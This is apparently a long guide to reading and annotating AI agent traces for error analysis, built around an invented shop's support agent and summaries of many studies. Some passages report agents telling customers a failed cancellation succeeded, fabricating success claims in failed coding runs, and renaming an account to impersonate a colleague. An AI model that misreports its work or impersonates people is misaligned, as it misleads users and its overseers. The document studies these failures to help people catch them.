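Complaints identify sessions where something mattered to a customer, but there aren't many complaints. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied about 6,300 conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers rated 0.6% of turns, and about 2% of conversations had a rating. If 2% of the shop's sessions were rated, that would be 80 sessions a month, including both good and bad ratings.

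People express more in what they type. Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of the developers' follow-up messages. It found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, and its labels matched human raters' labels 75% of the time. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which annotated 109 conversations turn by turn, found some form of feedback in more than half of the users' later messages in long conversations. The shop could search for customers who correct the agent or repeat themselves, as well as formal complaints.

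But customers can only complain about problems they notice. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. It marked 62,557 as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible failures, and 9% were mixed.

The 79% is probably too high for a shop. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so had no chance to object, and among longer conversations the invisible share fell to about 50%. The failure labels also came from one model, and Potts and Sudhof checked them mainly against another model's labels. Someone who has paid for a lamp also has more reason to complain than someone using a free chatbot. But even at 50%, a team that read only complaints would miss half of its failures.

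The customer with the desk lamp leaves the session believing the order is cancelled. Any complaint will come days later, when the lamp arrives, probably by email or phone. The complaint helps the team only if somebody connects it to the original session.

Complaints also can't show how often a failure occurs. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using such reporting rates to decide how common a side effect is.

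### Flags from existing checks

A team that already has a code check or a judge can read the sessions it flags. Searching for failed `cancel_order` calls, for example, would be the quickest way to find the desk lamp session. The drawback, according to Husain and Shankar's table, is that a classifier is biased toward the kinds of problems it can already detect.

*EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts results from clinical trial reports into a table and flags cells for human review based on disagreement between its agents. The flagged cells made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors, which left 60% of the errors in cells that were not flagged. Reviewing the flagged cells raised the table's accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random raised it only to 93.00%.

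A team with little data would do better to take a few traces for each of one or two simple signals than to combine several signals into one suspicion score and read from the top. Everyone then knows why each trace is in the batch. With a combined score, the choice of traces can depend heavily on how the signals are combined. *MetaCurate* (2026), on choosing training data for coding agents, tried five plausible ways of combining the same set of scores, and the resulting top-50 lists shared only about 20 to 41 runs on average. Two of the six criteria in a handwritten filter also gave almost every run the same score.

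Testing whether an automated check works requires reading sessions chosen without regard to its flags, because a team that reads only flagged sessions will see the check's false alarms but not the failures it missed. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, uses a panel of judges to filter out unsuccessful runs. To audit the panel, the researchers drew runs at random regardless of its verdict, because picking runs the panel had passed would have been circular.

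### How much targeting helps

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) compared three ways of choosing traces. They drew 100 traces with each method from public runs of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The first method chose traces at random, and the second chose conversations with at least ten user messages. The third used behavioural signals that ordinary code can detect, such as customers rephrasing a request, agents repeating themselves and tool calls that achieve nothing. Three annotators judged all 300 traces without knowing which method had selected each one. They called a trace informative if it suggested at least one plausible way to improve the agent.

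| | Random | Ten or more user messages | Behavioural signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative traces | 54% | 74% | 82% |
| Traces in which the task failed | 37% | 70% | 52% |
| Informative among successful traces | 41% | 50% | 67% |

Filtering by length and selecting by signals both beat random sampling. The difference between them could be chance (p = 0.23), so length filtering did fairly well for a method that takes a minute. But it worked largely by collecting failed tasks. The signals were better at finding problems in tasks that had nominally succeeded, such as a policy violation that did not affect the result.

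The study counts informative traces, not distinct failures, so all 82 could have shown the same few problems. The customers were also simulated, and the annotators agreed only moderately on which traces were informative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals miss conversations that are fluent and unremarkable but factually wrong. The desk lamp session might well be one of these, since it is short and the customer never objects. Its only visible oddity is the timeout, which their scheme would probably class as an environment problem, and they excluded such problems from the selection.

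### A batch of 100 for the shop

In the invented example, the team first draws 60 of the 4,000 sessions at random. From the rest, it adds 40 targeted ones: the 20 with the most tool calls and 20 in which the customer complained. There is about a one in four chance that the random 60 already include at least one of the month's 20 sessions with the most tool calls. Any such session stays in the random group, and the team replaces it in the targeted group with the session that has the next most tool calls.

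The team can estimate how common a failure is only from the 60 randomly chosen sessions. The 20 sessions with the most tool calls are 0.5% of the month's traffic but 20% of the batch, so a rate calculated from all 100 would give them 40 times their proper weight. In Chen and colleagues' data, tasks had failed in 37% of the random traces and 70% of the long ones, so including too many long traces can make failures look much more common than they are. The team should label each trace with the reason it was selected and calculate percentages only from the random group.

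A more elaborate design can estimate rates from an uneven sample. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares agent harnesses, over-samples runs that lost marks but records each run's probability of selection, so a run with a one in ten chance can count as ten runs in the totals. The shop could do this too if it drew its complaint sessions at random from all the complaints, but it already has 60 random traces, so the extra record-keeping would add little.

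Even sixty traces give only a rough estimate of how often a failure occurs. A failure that affects 10% of sessions would usually appear in between 2 and 11 of the sixty. This is precise enough to tell a common problem from an occasional one, but not to detect a modest improvement from one month to the next.

Later batches can include a larger share of targeted traces as the team learns which signals point to failures. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch, because they may reveal failures that the current signals miss. Without random traces, the team also couldn't estimate how often known failures occur or check whether a fix had worked across all traffic.

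A dedicated search works better than random sampling for rare, serious failures. If one session in 1,000 refunds the wrong card, the team would have to read 2,995 random traces for a 95% chance of seeing even one such refund. It could instead use code to list every refund that went to a different card from the one used for the order, then read all of those sessions. The examples it finds also help to define the failure.

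### Before there is any traffic

A team that has not launched yet can write its own requests and run them through the real system. It begins by choosing a few dimensions along which requests differ, and some values for each:

- what the customer wants: a cancellation, a return, a refund or delivery news
- the state of the order: processing, shipped, delivered, or one of two similar orders
- how the customer writes: clearly, vaguely, angrily, or with a change of mind halfway through

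These give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The team removes any that make no sense, then writes a message for each of the rest or has a language model write them. Without these combinations, a model asked for 64 customer messages is likely to produce many versions of the same few polite enquiries.

Each message then goes to the actual agent, with its usual instructions and tools and a test database. Only the request is synthetic. The tool calls, errors and replies are real, which would not be true if a model had invented the whole trace. The database has to match the scenario, so a request about a shipped order needs an order with that status. The team should also make some tools fail on purpose, because a test system in which `cancel_order` always works would never produce the desk lamp failure.

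Synthetic requests remain useful after launch. In *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) suggest that a team whose random sample turns up few problems should write queries to test whether the agent follows its rules.

For sessions with several turns, teams often have a second model play the customer and answer the agent's questions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for the people. Switching only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

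The failures also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer usually caused the problem. People misunderstood things, left out details or did only part of what the task required. A team that relied on simulation would see too many of the agent's mistakes and too few of the misunderstandings it will need to handle. The study used a single agent, built on GPT-4o, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer ones.

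*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) provides similar evidence on a larger scale, comparing 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when something went wrong.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), it may reveal information it should have withheld, invent facts or end the conversation early, all without changing the agent's score. Automatic checks don't reliably catch simulator faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four evaluation suites on simulators altered to give one agent more favourable feedback, and none detected the change. People reading these traces therefore need to read the customer's side as critically as the agent's.

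The team can't use synthetic sessions to estimate how often a failure will happen, because it chose the mix of requests itself. If a quarter of the combinations involve a refund, a quarter of the traces will too, however often real customers ask for one. Synthetic sessions also leave out anything the team didn't think of, such as the oddly worded rent question that confused Nurture Boss's assistant. Once the shop has real sessions, it should draw its random sample from those, and it can keep using synthetic requests to cover situations that haven't yet come up in real traffic.

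## Reading a trace and writing notes on it

Someone who opens the desk lamp session at step 1 and reads straight through will spend most of the time on instructions and tool calls that worked. *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025), one of Husain and Shankar's answers, recommends another order. The reader first judges whether the whole conversation met the user's goal, starting with the parts the user could see, and only then looks at the tool calls. For the desk lamp session, that means:

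1. Find out what the customer wanted. Step 2 has the request, which is to cancel the lamp ordered that morning.
2. Read what the customer saw. The agent asked for confirmation in step 5. In step 9 it told the customer that the order was cancelled and a refund was on its way.
3. Decide whether the customer got what they wanted. Order 7316 still has the status "processing" in step 10, so the session fails.
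4. Work back to the earliest error that led to the failure. The message in step 9 is false, and it follows a timeout in step 8. Before that, the agent had found the right order, the customer had agreed, and the call in step 7 had the right order number. The timeout is the first upstream failure.
5. Write a note and open the next trace.

A reader who trusts the agent's last message can easily get the pass or fail decision wrong. Zhao and colleagues, who studied coding agents that work at the command line, found fabricated claims of success in 26% of failed runs. *AI Evals* suggests asking "Has an appointment been made?" rather than "Did the tool call succeed?". It also recommends showing the reader the result, such as a confirmation or a changed record, beside the conversation. For the shop, the result would be the order's current status.

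In the podcast episode *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain says that a person who knows the product can scan a trace in about 30 seconds. Husain skips the instructions, which are nearly the same in every session, and accepts that he will miss some things. Strick van Linschoten reports that 100 traces take about an hour. This pace works only when the fault is visible in the conversation or, for a case like the desk lamp session, when the screen also shows the order's status.

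### Useful and useless notes

Here are three notes that someone might write on the desk lamp session:

| Note | What a colleague could do with it later |
|---|---|
| "Janky cancellation" | Nothing, without rereading the trace |
| "`cancel_order` timed out, but the agent told the customer the order was cancelled. Still processing." | Group it with other sessions in which the agent reported success without evidence |
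| "Instructions need a rule for failed tools" | Group it with other suspected gaps in the instructions, whatever happened to the customers |

In *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), an episode of Lenny's Podcast, Husain uses the word "janky" in a note on one of Nurture Boss's conversations. A few traces later, he advises against using the word. The assistant in that trace had transferred a call without telling the customer, and he writes "Did not confirm call transfer with user". Shankar explains that a person or model sorting the notes can't do anything with "janky" unless they remember what prompted it.

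A note should also include what the first upstream failure led to. If the reader wrote only "`cancel_order` timed out", the note would describe a slow order system but leave out the false message that misled the customer. One or two short sentences can cover both the failure and its result.

Many of the notes in these demonstrations say what the agent should have done. For the oddly worded question about "four month rent", Vo (2025), in *Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows*, suggests "Should have asked follow-up questions because user intent was unclear." In another conversation, a person asked to be told when a one-bedroom apartment with a study became available, and the assistant replied that it had no specific information. Husain's note was "Should have handed off to a human". Such notes are useful because they record what the reader expected. But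 the second one also specifies a remedy, and the assistant might instead have saved the request and written to the person later. "Did not act on a request to be told about apartments with a study" would describe the failure without choosing between these remedies.

Husain skips traces in which he finds nothing wrong. The shop's team should at least mark them as passes. It can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many traces it read, and it will need examples of good sessions to test a judge.

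### Faults outside the model

*AI Evals* advises readers to write down anything that makes the product less useful, including missing features and ordinary software bugs. If a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader should note it even if the agent cannot fetch one.

Nurture Boss had several faults of this kind. People who text tend to split a sentence across four or five messages, and the assistant replied to the fragments. It also formatted some replies in Markdown, so customers reading them as text messages would have seen stray asterisks and brackets. A better model might have coped with the fragments, but the obvious fix for both problems is to change the software around the model.

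Researchers often exclude such faults. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), a paper on finding the steps that contribute to an agent's failure, left out runs that failed only because an outside service timed out. The steps to blame in those runs were obvious and had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. The shop should keep sessions like these, just as it keeps the ones that crash.

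### Why causes can wait

Husain and Shankar want trace readers to ask why something went wrong only after the team has decided which problems to fix. In their experience, readers who wait write better notes and get through more traces. Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications* also advises describing the behaviour rather than diagnosing it.

The failure in the desk lamp session has several possible causes. The instructions contain no rule for a failed tool, the order system may be too slow, the 30-second limit may be too short, and the harness did not check the order's status itself before returning to the model. An engineer would need the order system's logs and perhaps some experiments to identify the right one. That would be a lot of work for a fault that might affect only one session a month.

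A reader can also infer the wrong cause from a single trace. Vo reports that one Nurture Boss failure came from instructions that omitted the current date, so the assistant could not work out what "tomorrow" meant. Someone who had seen only one booking on the wrong day might have blamed the scheduling tool. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (2025), a set of notes on Husain and Shankar's course, recommends trying to reproduce a failure with a single message once the team starts looking for causes. If the agent still gets a product's price wrong when asked only for the price, the length of the conversation didn't cause the error.

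Finding the first upstream failure takes some causal reasoning, because the reader has to decide which errors led to which. But the reader only needs to locate that failure in the trace. If they immediately recognise what caused it, it makes sense to record the cause in a separate field, where it won't affect how anyone groups the notes.

### Pass or fail instead of a score

*AI Evals* argues for marking each session pass or fail instead of scoring it from 1 to 5. Pass or fail is quicker and makes the reader decide what counts as acceptable. A score seems to give more information, but two readers may not agree on what separates a 3 from a 4, and people tend to choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision.

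Husain and Shankar also say that a scale requires a larger sample to detect a difference. If readers use the scale consistently, five levels contain more information than two, and merging them loses some of it. Their claim holds only when inconsistent scoring adds enough noise to outweigh that loss.

A pass-or-fail mark doesn't show how serious a failure was or how much of the task the agent completed. An agent that sends a refund a day late fails, and so does one that sends it to a stranger. If a customer asks to cancel two orders and the agent cancels only one, the session fails just as if it had cancelled neither. Husain and Shankar handle partial success by splitting the goal into parts and giving each its own pass or fail, for example by checking whether each of five expected facts appears in a reply. That doesn't capture severity, so the shop might add a simple mark for failures that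 cost a customer money.

### Who should read

Husain and Shankar recommend giving the final say to one person, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". It should be someone who knows the subject and the users, such as a lawyer for a legal tool or a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. Often it is the product manager. At the shop, it would probably be whoever runs customer service. On Lenny's Podcast, Husain mainly argues that a committee can make the reading so much work that the team gives it up.

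One of Nurture Boss's conversations shows why knowledge of the product matters. Someone planning to move from California to Texas accepted the assistant's offer of a virtual tour, and the assistant confirmed a booking. The property offered no virtual tours, and the tool had booked an in-person visit. Husain knew this, but the conversation would look like good service to a reader who didn't.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They had a language model read the first part of each coding run and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. When the model was given only the task's name, it caught 3% of the cases in which the agent had ignored a requirement. When it was given the task's core requirements, it caught 22%. The experiment tested a model on unfinished runs, but people also can't notice that an agent ignored a requirement they don't know about.

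With a single reader, nobody notices when that person is wrong or their standards shift. A company that works in several countries or fields may also have no one who can judge every trace. For conversations in a language the team doesn't speak, *AI Evals* recommends a reader who knows the customers' culture as well as their language, since a translation may not show whether the tone was right. When several people read, they should label the same traces independently before discussing them, and measure how well they agree. For each disagreement, they look for a rule that would settle it, add the rule to the definitions and relabel the affected traces. If they still disagree, the expert decides and writes down the reason.

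Husain and Shankar suggest that engineers and product staff read traces together at first, because engineers spot tool errors and failed searches, while product staff spot confusing replies and unmet expectations. The shop's service manager may not know that a timeout leaves the state of an order uncertain, but an engineer only has to explain it once. Later, the expert can do most of the reading alone. Engineers can also start without an expert. Husain says he often finds faults in traces from fields he knows little about, such as an assistant that doesn't ask a follow-up question when a request is obviously vague.

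Husain and Shankar consider outsourcing error analysis a big mistake in most cases, although an outside firm can supply many readers quickly and its staff have no stake in the product looking good. Outside readers tend to label superficially because they lack knowledge that nobody has written down, and the people who could improve the product don't see how it fails. Husain and Shankar accept outside help for translation and for mechanical checks, such as whether a phone number is valid, and they don't object to hiring experts when the company has none of its own. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate medical content. If an in-house expert has very little time, the team can ask them to think aloud for an hour while reading a handful of traces.

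All this advice comes from consulting and teaching. None of these sources compares the failures one expert finds with those a group or an outside firm finds.

### How early errors enter

*How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* claims that fixing the first upstream failure often resolves the errors that depend on it, which is the reason to note that failure. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on where errors begin.

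In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were research questions. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and followed a four-page protocol to record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The researchers have not measured how often a person using the same protocol would agree with Claude.

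For 88 of the runs, the public collection Who&When also has a human label for the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. In these runs, the median origin of the failure was 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the origin and the symptom was 67% of the run. The step the model marked as the origin matched the human label in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, this was usually because the agents' plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, which the decisive step then acted on.

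These numbers fit the rule but are weaker evidence than they seem. The protocol told the model to look for the earliest fault, so the early origins are partly a result of the instructions. The gap is long partly because Wang and colleagues defined the symptom as the step where the system gave its wrong final answer or the run ended, although signs of trouble often appeared sooner. In 72% of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before that point.

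Their comparison of symptoms and origins is more useful to someone writing notes. The model labelled 44 runs with the symptom "incorrect verification", meaning that an agent had checked the work and wrongly approved it. The failures had five different origins, including invented facts, misread results and garbled handovers between agents. If a reader noted only that the check had failed, all 44 runs would be grouped together despite needing different fixes.

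Zhao and colleagues have firmer evidence because people decided the final annotations. A model drafted them, then two people independently reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs and settled any differences. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. The typical run was beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure didn't appear until around step 16.

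In one run, the agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder before git reported at step 23 that there was no repository there. A reader who began at the error message would have to go back 21 steps to find where the run went wrong.

Support sessions are often much shorter than these runs. The desk lamp session has only two steps between the timeout and the end. Both studies also identified origins in hindsight, without correcting the first error and rerunning the agent, so they can't confirm that later errors would disappear.

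Readers may also disagree about which step is the origin. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models each picked the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed in 766 runs, and people had to decide 384. Definitions of the origin differ too. The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) favour the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still made an error. In the desk lamp session, that would be the false message in step 9, not the timeout. The shop's team doesn't need to spend long choosing between them, since a good note mentions both.

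### A crash that the labels missed

Wang and colleagues also found a fault they hadn't been looking for. Who&When includes 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One. In many of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the run by rejecting a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. The software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

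A text search of the raw records found this crash in 26 of the 58 runs (45%), and 25 of those 26 ended with such an answer. In 21 of those 25, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browses the web. The search didn't use a language model, so these counts don't depend on the quality of Claude's annotation.

The 21 labels may still be right, because an earlier error may have ruined the run before the crash. But each label could only identify an agent and a step, so it couldn't record that the harness had made up the answer. Wang and colleagues added a field for harness faults to their own protocol only after a pilot on 20 traces. A reader writing free-text notes can record such a fault from the start, if they look at how the session ended.

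### When the first error is the wrong one to note

Agents often recover from their errors. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent overcame. On Lenny's Podcast, Husain tells people reading traces to write down the first thing they see wrong and move on. Someone who follows this literally while reading from the top may record an error that did no lasting harm. In most of the 11 runs where Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than the human labels in Who&When did, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents repaired it and a different fault caused the failure.

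Working back from the outcome helps to avoid this. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test of methods for locating errors in long runs, takes this approach by defining the root as the earliest decisive error that remains unrepaired at the end. If the shop's agent first picks the wrong order and corrects itself when the customer objects, that mistake isn't why a later refund failed, though the reader might still note it as an annoyance.

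A session can also contain several unrelated faults. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs, and eight of these were harness faults. Husain noted two faults in the conversation about the virtual tour. When the customer pointed out that the booking was for the wrong day, the assistant said it had rescheduled the tour, but it had booked a second one and left the first in place. This would have been a fault even if the property had offered virtual tours.

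Readers who always stop at the first failure will undercount faults that tend to come late in a session, such as a poor handover to a human. Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure, then add independent ones as they gain experience. To tell whether a later fault is independent, the reader can ask whether it would still be wrong if the earlier error had never happened.

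A successful run has no failure to trace back, but the agent may still have worked poorly. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working solution through a poor process, for instance by retrying blindly or never checking its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. A formula classified the runs, largely by comparing each one with other successful runs of the same task, so the percentages depend on the chosen cut-off and an unusual but sensible approach could score badly.

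The shop should worry about an agent that cancels the right order without asking the customer to confirm. The session passes because the customer is satisfied and the database is correct, but the agent has broken one of the shop's rules. The reader should therefore check the tool calls in passing sessions too, and write a note when the agent got the right result by luck.

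## Reading very long traces

Suppose the shop's developers also use a coding agent, and one of them asks it to add partial refunds without changing the function `refund_order`, because the checkout depends on it. The agent takes 900 steps, averaging 400 tokens each (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word). The full trace is 360,000 tokens, or about 270,000 words, and would take 18 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

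The agent reports in its last message that partial refunds work, but the shop's checkout tests now fail. Reading the trace from the start to find out why would take more than two working days. A reviewer could instead read only part of the trace or have a model read it, but either approach can miss the failure.

### Folding and extraction

*AI Evals* recommends a review tool that shows the conversation first and keeps tool outputs folded until the reader opens them. If tool output makes up 70% of the refund session, folding it leaves 81,000 words, or about five and a half hours of reading. A coding session contains little conversation, so the reader would start with the developer's request, the agent's final message and the code changes.

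Folding can easily hide the failure. In the desk lamp session, the timeout is in a tool result, and everything around it is a polite exchange. A folded entry should still show the tool's name and whether the call succeeded, and entries with errors should stay unfolded. Even then, a reader will miss a command that fails without an error message.

When a trace is still too long, Husain and Shankar suggest asking the expert what they need to check, then building a tool that extracts that information and links it to its place in the trace. For an answer about a long contract, the tool could show the relevant clauses and link each one to its page.

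*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), includes a case where an extract would help. An agent had to choose between two readers' markings on each of nine chest X-rays. It delivered all three required tables, covering all nine cases, but scored only 0.33 out of 1. It had examined just a few images in detail and relied on coordinates and rules of thumb for the later ones. A table with one row per X-ray and links to every step where the agent viewed it would make this obvious.

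When an agent acts on other systems, a list of the steps that changed something is often a good extract of the trace. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. The log has 201 events, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Someone who read only those two steps would understand most of what went wrong.

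They would not see that the agent never searched the staff directory, because an extract of changes leaves out steps the agent should have taken but didn't. An extract also covers only what the expert thought to ask for. Husain and Shankar advise always validating this kind of extraction with the expert.

### Finding where the run broke

A long run usually has stages, such as studying the existing code, planning, writing the change and testing it. The reader can check the work after each stage to find the last one where it was still good. For the refund session, a developer could run the checkout tests on versions of the code taken from every 100th step. Halving the range after each test means at most four test runs. The tests pass at step 400 and fail at step 500, so the developer has 100 steps left to read, which takes two hours.

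Halving is reliable only if a broken state stays broken. If the agent broke and repaired the checkout several times, the search would find one of the breaks, but perhaps not the one that mattered. A stage can also pass its tests while the agent is already working from a wrong assumption. In the refund session, the agent lost the instruction about `refund_order` at step 350 but didn't change the function until step 412, so the tests at step 400 could not detect the problem. If the team records the stage in which each run broke, it can later count the breaks by stage in a matrix.

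Searching backwards from the symptom is often quicker. The failing test reports that a call to `refund_order` lacks an argument, and a text search for the function's name leads to step 412. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. The final count, at step 19, was five instead of six. It came from a comparison at step 16, which used a table retrieved at step 12. The table was correct and included *Demon Slayer*, but the agent left that film out of the comparison, so the error was at step 16.

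The DeFA method has a model trace these links. It identified the exact decisive step in 52.7% of the 184 failed runs of Who&When. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between steps but kept the same list of suspect steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%. Knowing how one step led to another evidently helped the model choose among several plausible errors.

A backward search follows one chain, so it can miss an independent fault elsewhere in the run. It also works poorly for omissions, such as a test the agent never ran, because they leave no text to search for.

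### How trace length affects models' error-finding

Some models can take in a million tokens, so the refund session would fit, but finding the error in it is much harder. *TRAJDEBUG* gave failed traces to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each for the step with the earliest decisive error. On 400 customer-service traces averaging 29 steps, the models named the exact step in 41.5% to 52.5% of cases. On 86 coding traces averaging 120 steps, that fell to between 7% and 17%.

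Length may not explain the whole drop. A random guess would be right about once in 29 tries on the service traces and once in 120 on the longer coding traces. The best model was right about 15 times as often as chance on the service traces and 21 times as often on the coding traces, so relative to guessing it did slightly better on the long ones. The coding traces were also harder for people, and chance-corrected agreement among the three annotators fell from 0.91 to 0.67. The test also cut off text that exceeded a limit, so the models may not have seen all of the longest traces. Still, absolute accuracy matters most to a team that wants to rely on the answer, and even the best model named the wrong step about five times out of six on the coding traces.

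Other tests mostly found lower accuracy on longer traces. DeFA, using the model GLM-5.2, was right on 45.8% of the Who&When traces with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) examined the longest quarter of the traces in each of its datasets. On these, models' accuracy fell more at finding the first error than at judging individual steps, and the strongest models declined less than small open ones. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) is a partial exception, because it found no clear relationship between length and accuracy for automatically assembled agent teams when using a small model, Qwen-7B. Very long traces from hand-built systems were still difficult.

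A model's ability to locate an error can also depend on where the error occurs in the trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed traces from three agent systems. In traces from one system, Magentic-One, the models located 52% of the errors that occurred in the last third of the trace, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. The other two systems showed no such pattern. This is a serious weakness for Magentic-One traces because the decisive errors were concentrated in the early steps.

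Models may still be able to point a person to the right area. When GLM-5.2 was given a whole Who&When trace at once, it identified the exact step in 17.9% of cases and came within three steps in 68.5%. The second figure is less useful than it sounds, because about two thirds of those traces average only nine steps, so three steps either way covers most of such a trace.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should read a trace step by step or all at once. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, found that models located errors better step by step. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on TraceElephant. The table shows how often models named the exact step where the error occurred when they had not seen the correct answer to the task. The Who&When results are from Deng and colleagues, who used GLM-5.2. "Halving" means that the model repeatedly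 chooses the half of the trace that it thinks contains the error.

| How the model reads the trace | Who&When | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 12.5% |
| Halving | 31.5% | 9.1% |

Deng and colleagues tested much newer models on the 2025 study's data, and step-by-step reading again beat reading everything at once, so the disagreement probably comes from the traces. TraceElephant includes each agent's full input, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the later prompts in step-by-step reading became too long for the models. A team should try more than one method on its own traces before choosing.

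### Chunks, memos and step indexes

Another approach is to cut the trace into chunks and read them in order, carrying forward a memo of the task, its constraints, the work so far and any open problems. The automated coding system AutoTraceGT also works in chunks. The advice in *AI Evals* on chunk size for long documents applies to traces too. Large chunks work well when the answer is short, such as whether the agent ever ran the checkout tests. For an answer that grows with the text, such as a list of everything that went wrong, smaller chunks give more complete results. Husain and Shankar recommend cutting at natural boundaries and testing different sizes to find the best one.

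A running memo covers only the chunks read so far, so someone who sees an error in the third chunk can't know whether the agent will repair it in the seventh. Such repairs are common. In the 50 failed traces that *TRAJDEBUG* annotates in detail, the agents later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that weren't decisive. A reader who flagged every error chunk by chunk would flag many harmless ones.

DeFA deals with this by giving the model one segment in full, along with summaries of all earlier and later segments. The later summaries show whether the agent used, corrected or abandoned a piece of information. Without segmentation, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 44.6%.

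*TRAJDEBUG* gives the model three levels of detail when it checks a step: the step and the task instructions in full, a medium-length summary of the two steps before it, and brief notes on everything earlier. When the researchers replaced this scheme with plain truncation, accuracy on the service traces fell from 52.75% to 20%, which was worse than the 42.75% they got by simply asking the same model for the error.

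A more detailed alternative gives every step its own index entry. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a model record each step's purpose, reasoning, action and any sign that information is missing. They then use further prompts to check the entries for specific faults, such as an action that doesn't match its stated purpose. On the hand-built Who&When systems, which have the longer traces, this method located 22% to 34% of the errors. A person could use the same index as a table of contents, though the model may have recorded a step's purpose incorrectly.

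### Summary cards

Sun and colleagues used written cards to classify the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, on *Agents' Last Exam*. For each failed task, a second agent, OpenAI's Codex, received the folder of files that the run had left behind: a log of the agent's interactions, data about the run, the scoring results and a record of events. It wrote a card with five sections:

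1. a one-sentence verdict and the most important problem
2. a plain description of the task and its constraints
3. what the agent did right
4. what the agent did wrong, with confirmed errors kept apart from suspected causes
5. the score, the likely scoring criteria and how confident the writer was

Every claim had to cite a specific file and field. The prompt prohibited Codex from reading the full transcript, to limit cost. Sun and colleagues thought the interaction log summarized the agent's actions well enough.

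GPT-4o then read each card and assigned the failure to a category. Choosing a wrong strategy or giving up early accounted for 47% of the classified failures, missing knowledge or invented information for 31%, and faulty execution for 22%.

The citations let a reader easily check claims against the evidence, but they don't reveal omissions. If the interaction log left out the decisive tool result, Codex could not put it on the card and GPT-4o could not recover it. The appendix describing this procedure mentions no human check of the cards, so the percentages are best treated as a rough guide to where to look.

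A team could copy the format and relax the ban. For the refund session, it might let the model search the full transcript for terms and read the steps around each match. The model would read more tokens than in a short log but far fewer than the full 360,000, and it could check its main claims against the original record.

### When the trace no longer shows what the model saw

Long sessions often exceed the amount of text a model can take in. The harness then compacts the context by replacing older material with something shorter. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI give the model the compacted version in place of the full history. Each later compaction starts from the previous one, so it can lose more information but can't recover what was already lost.

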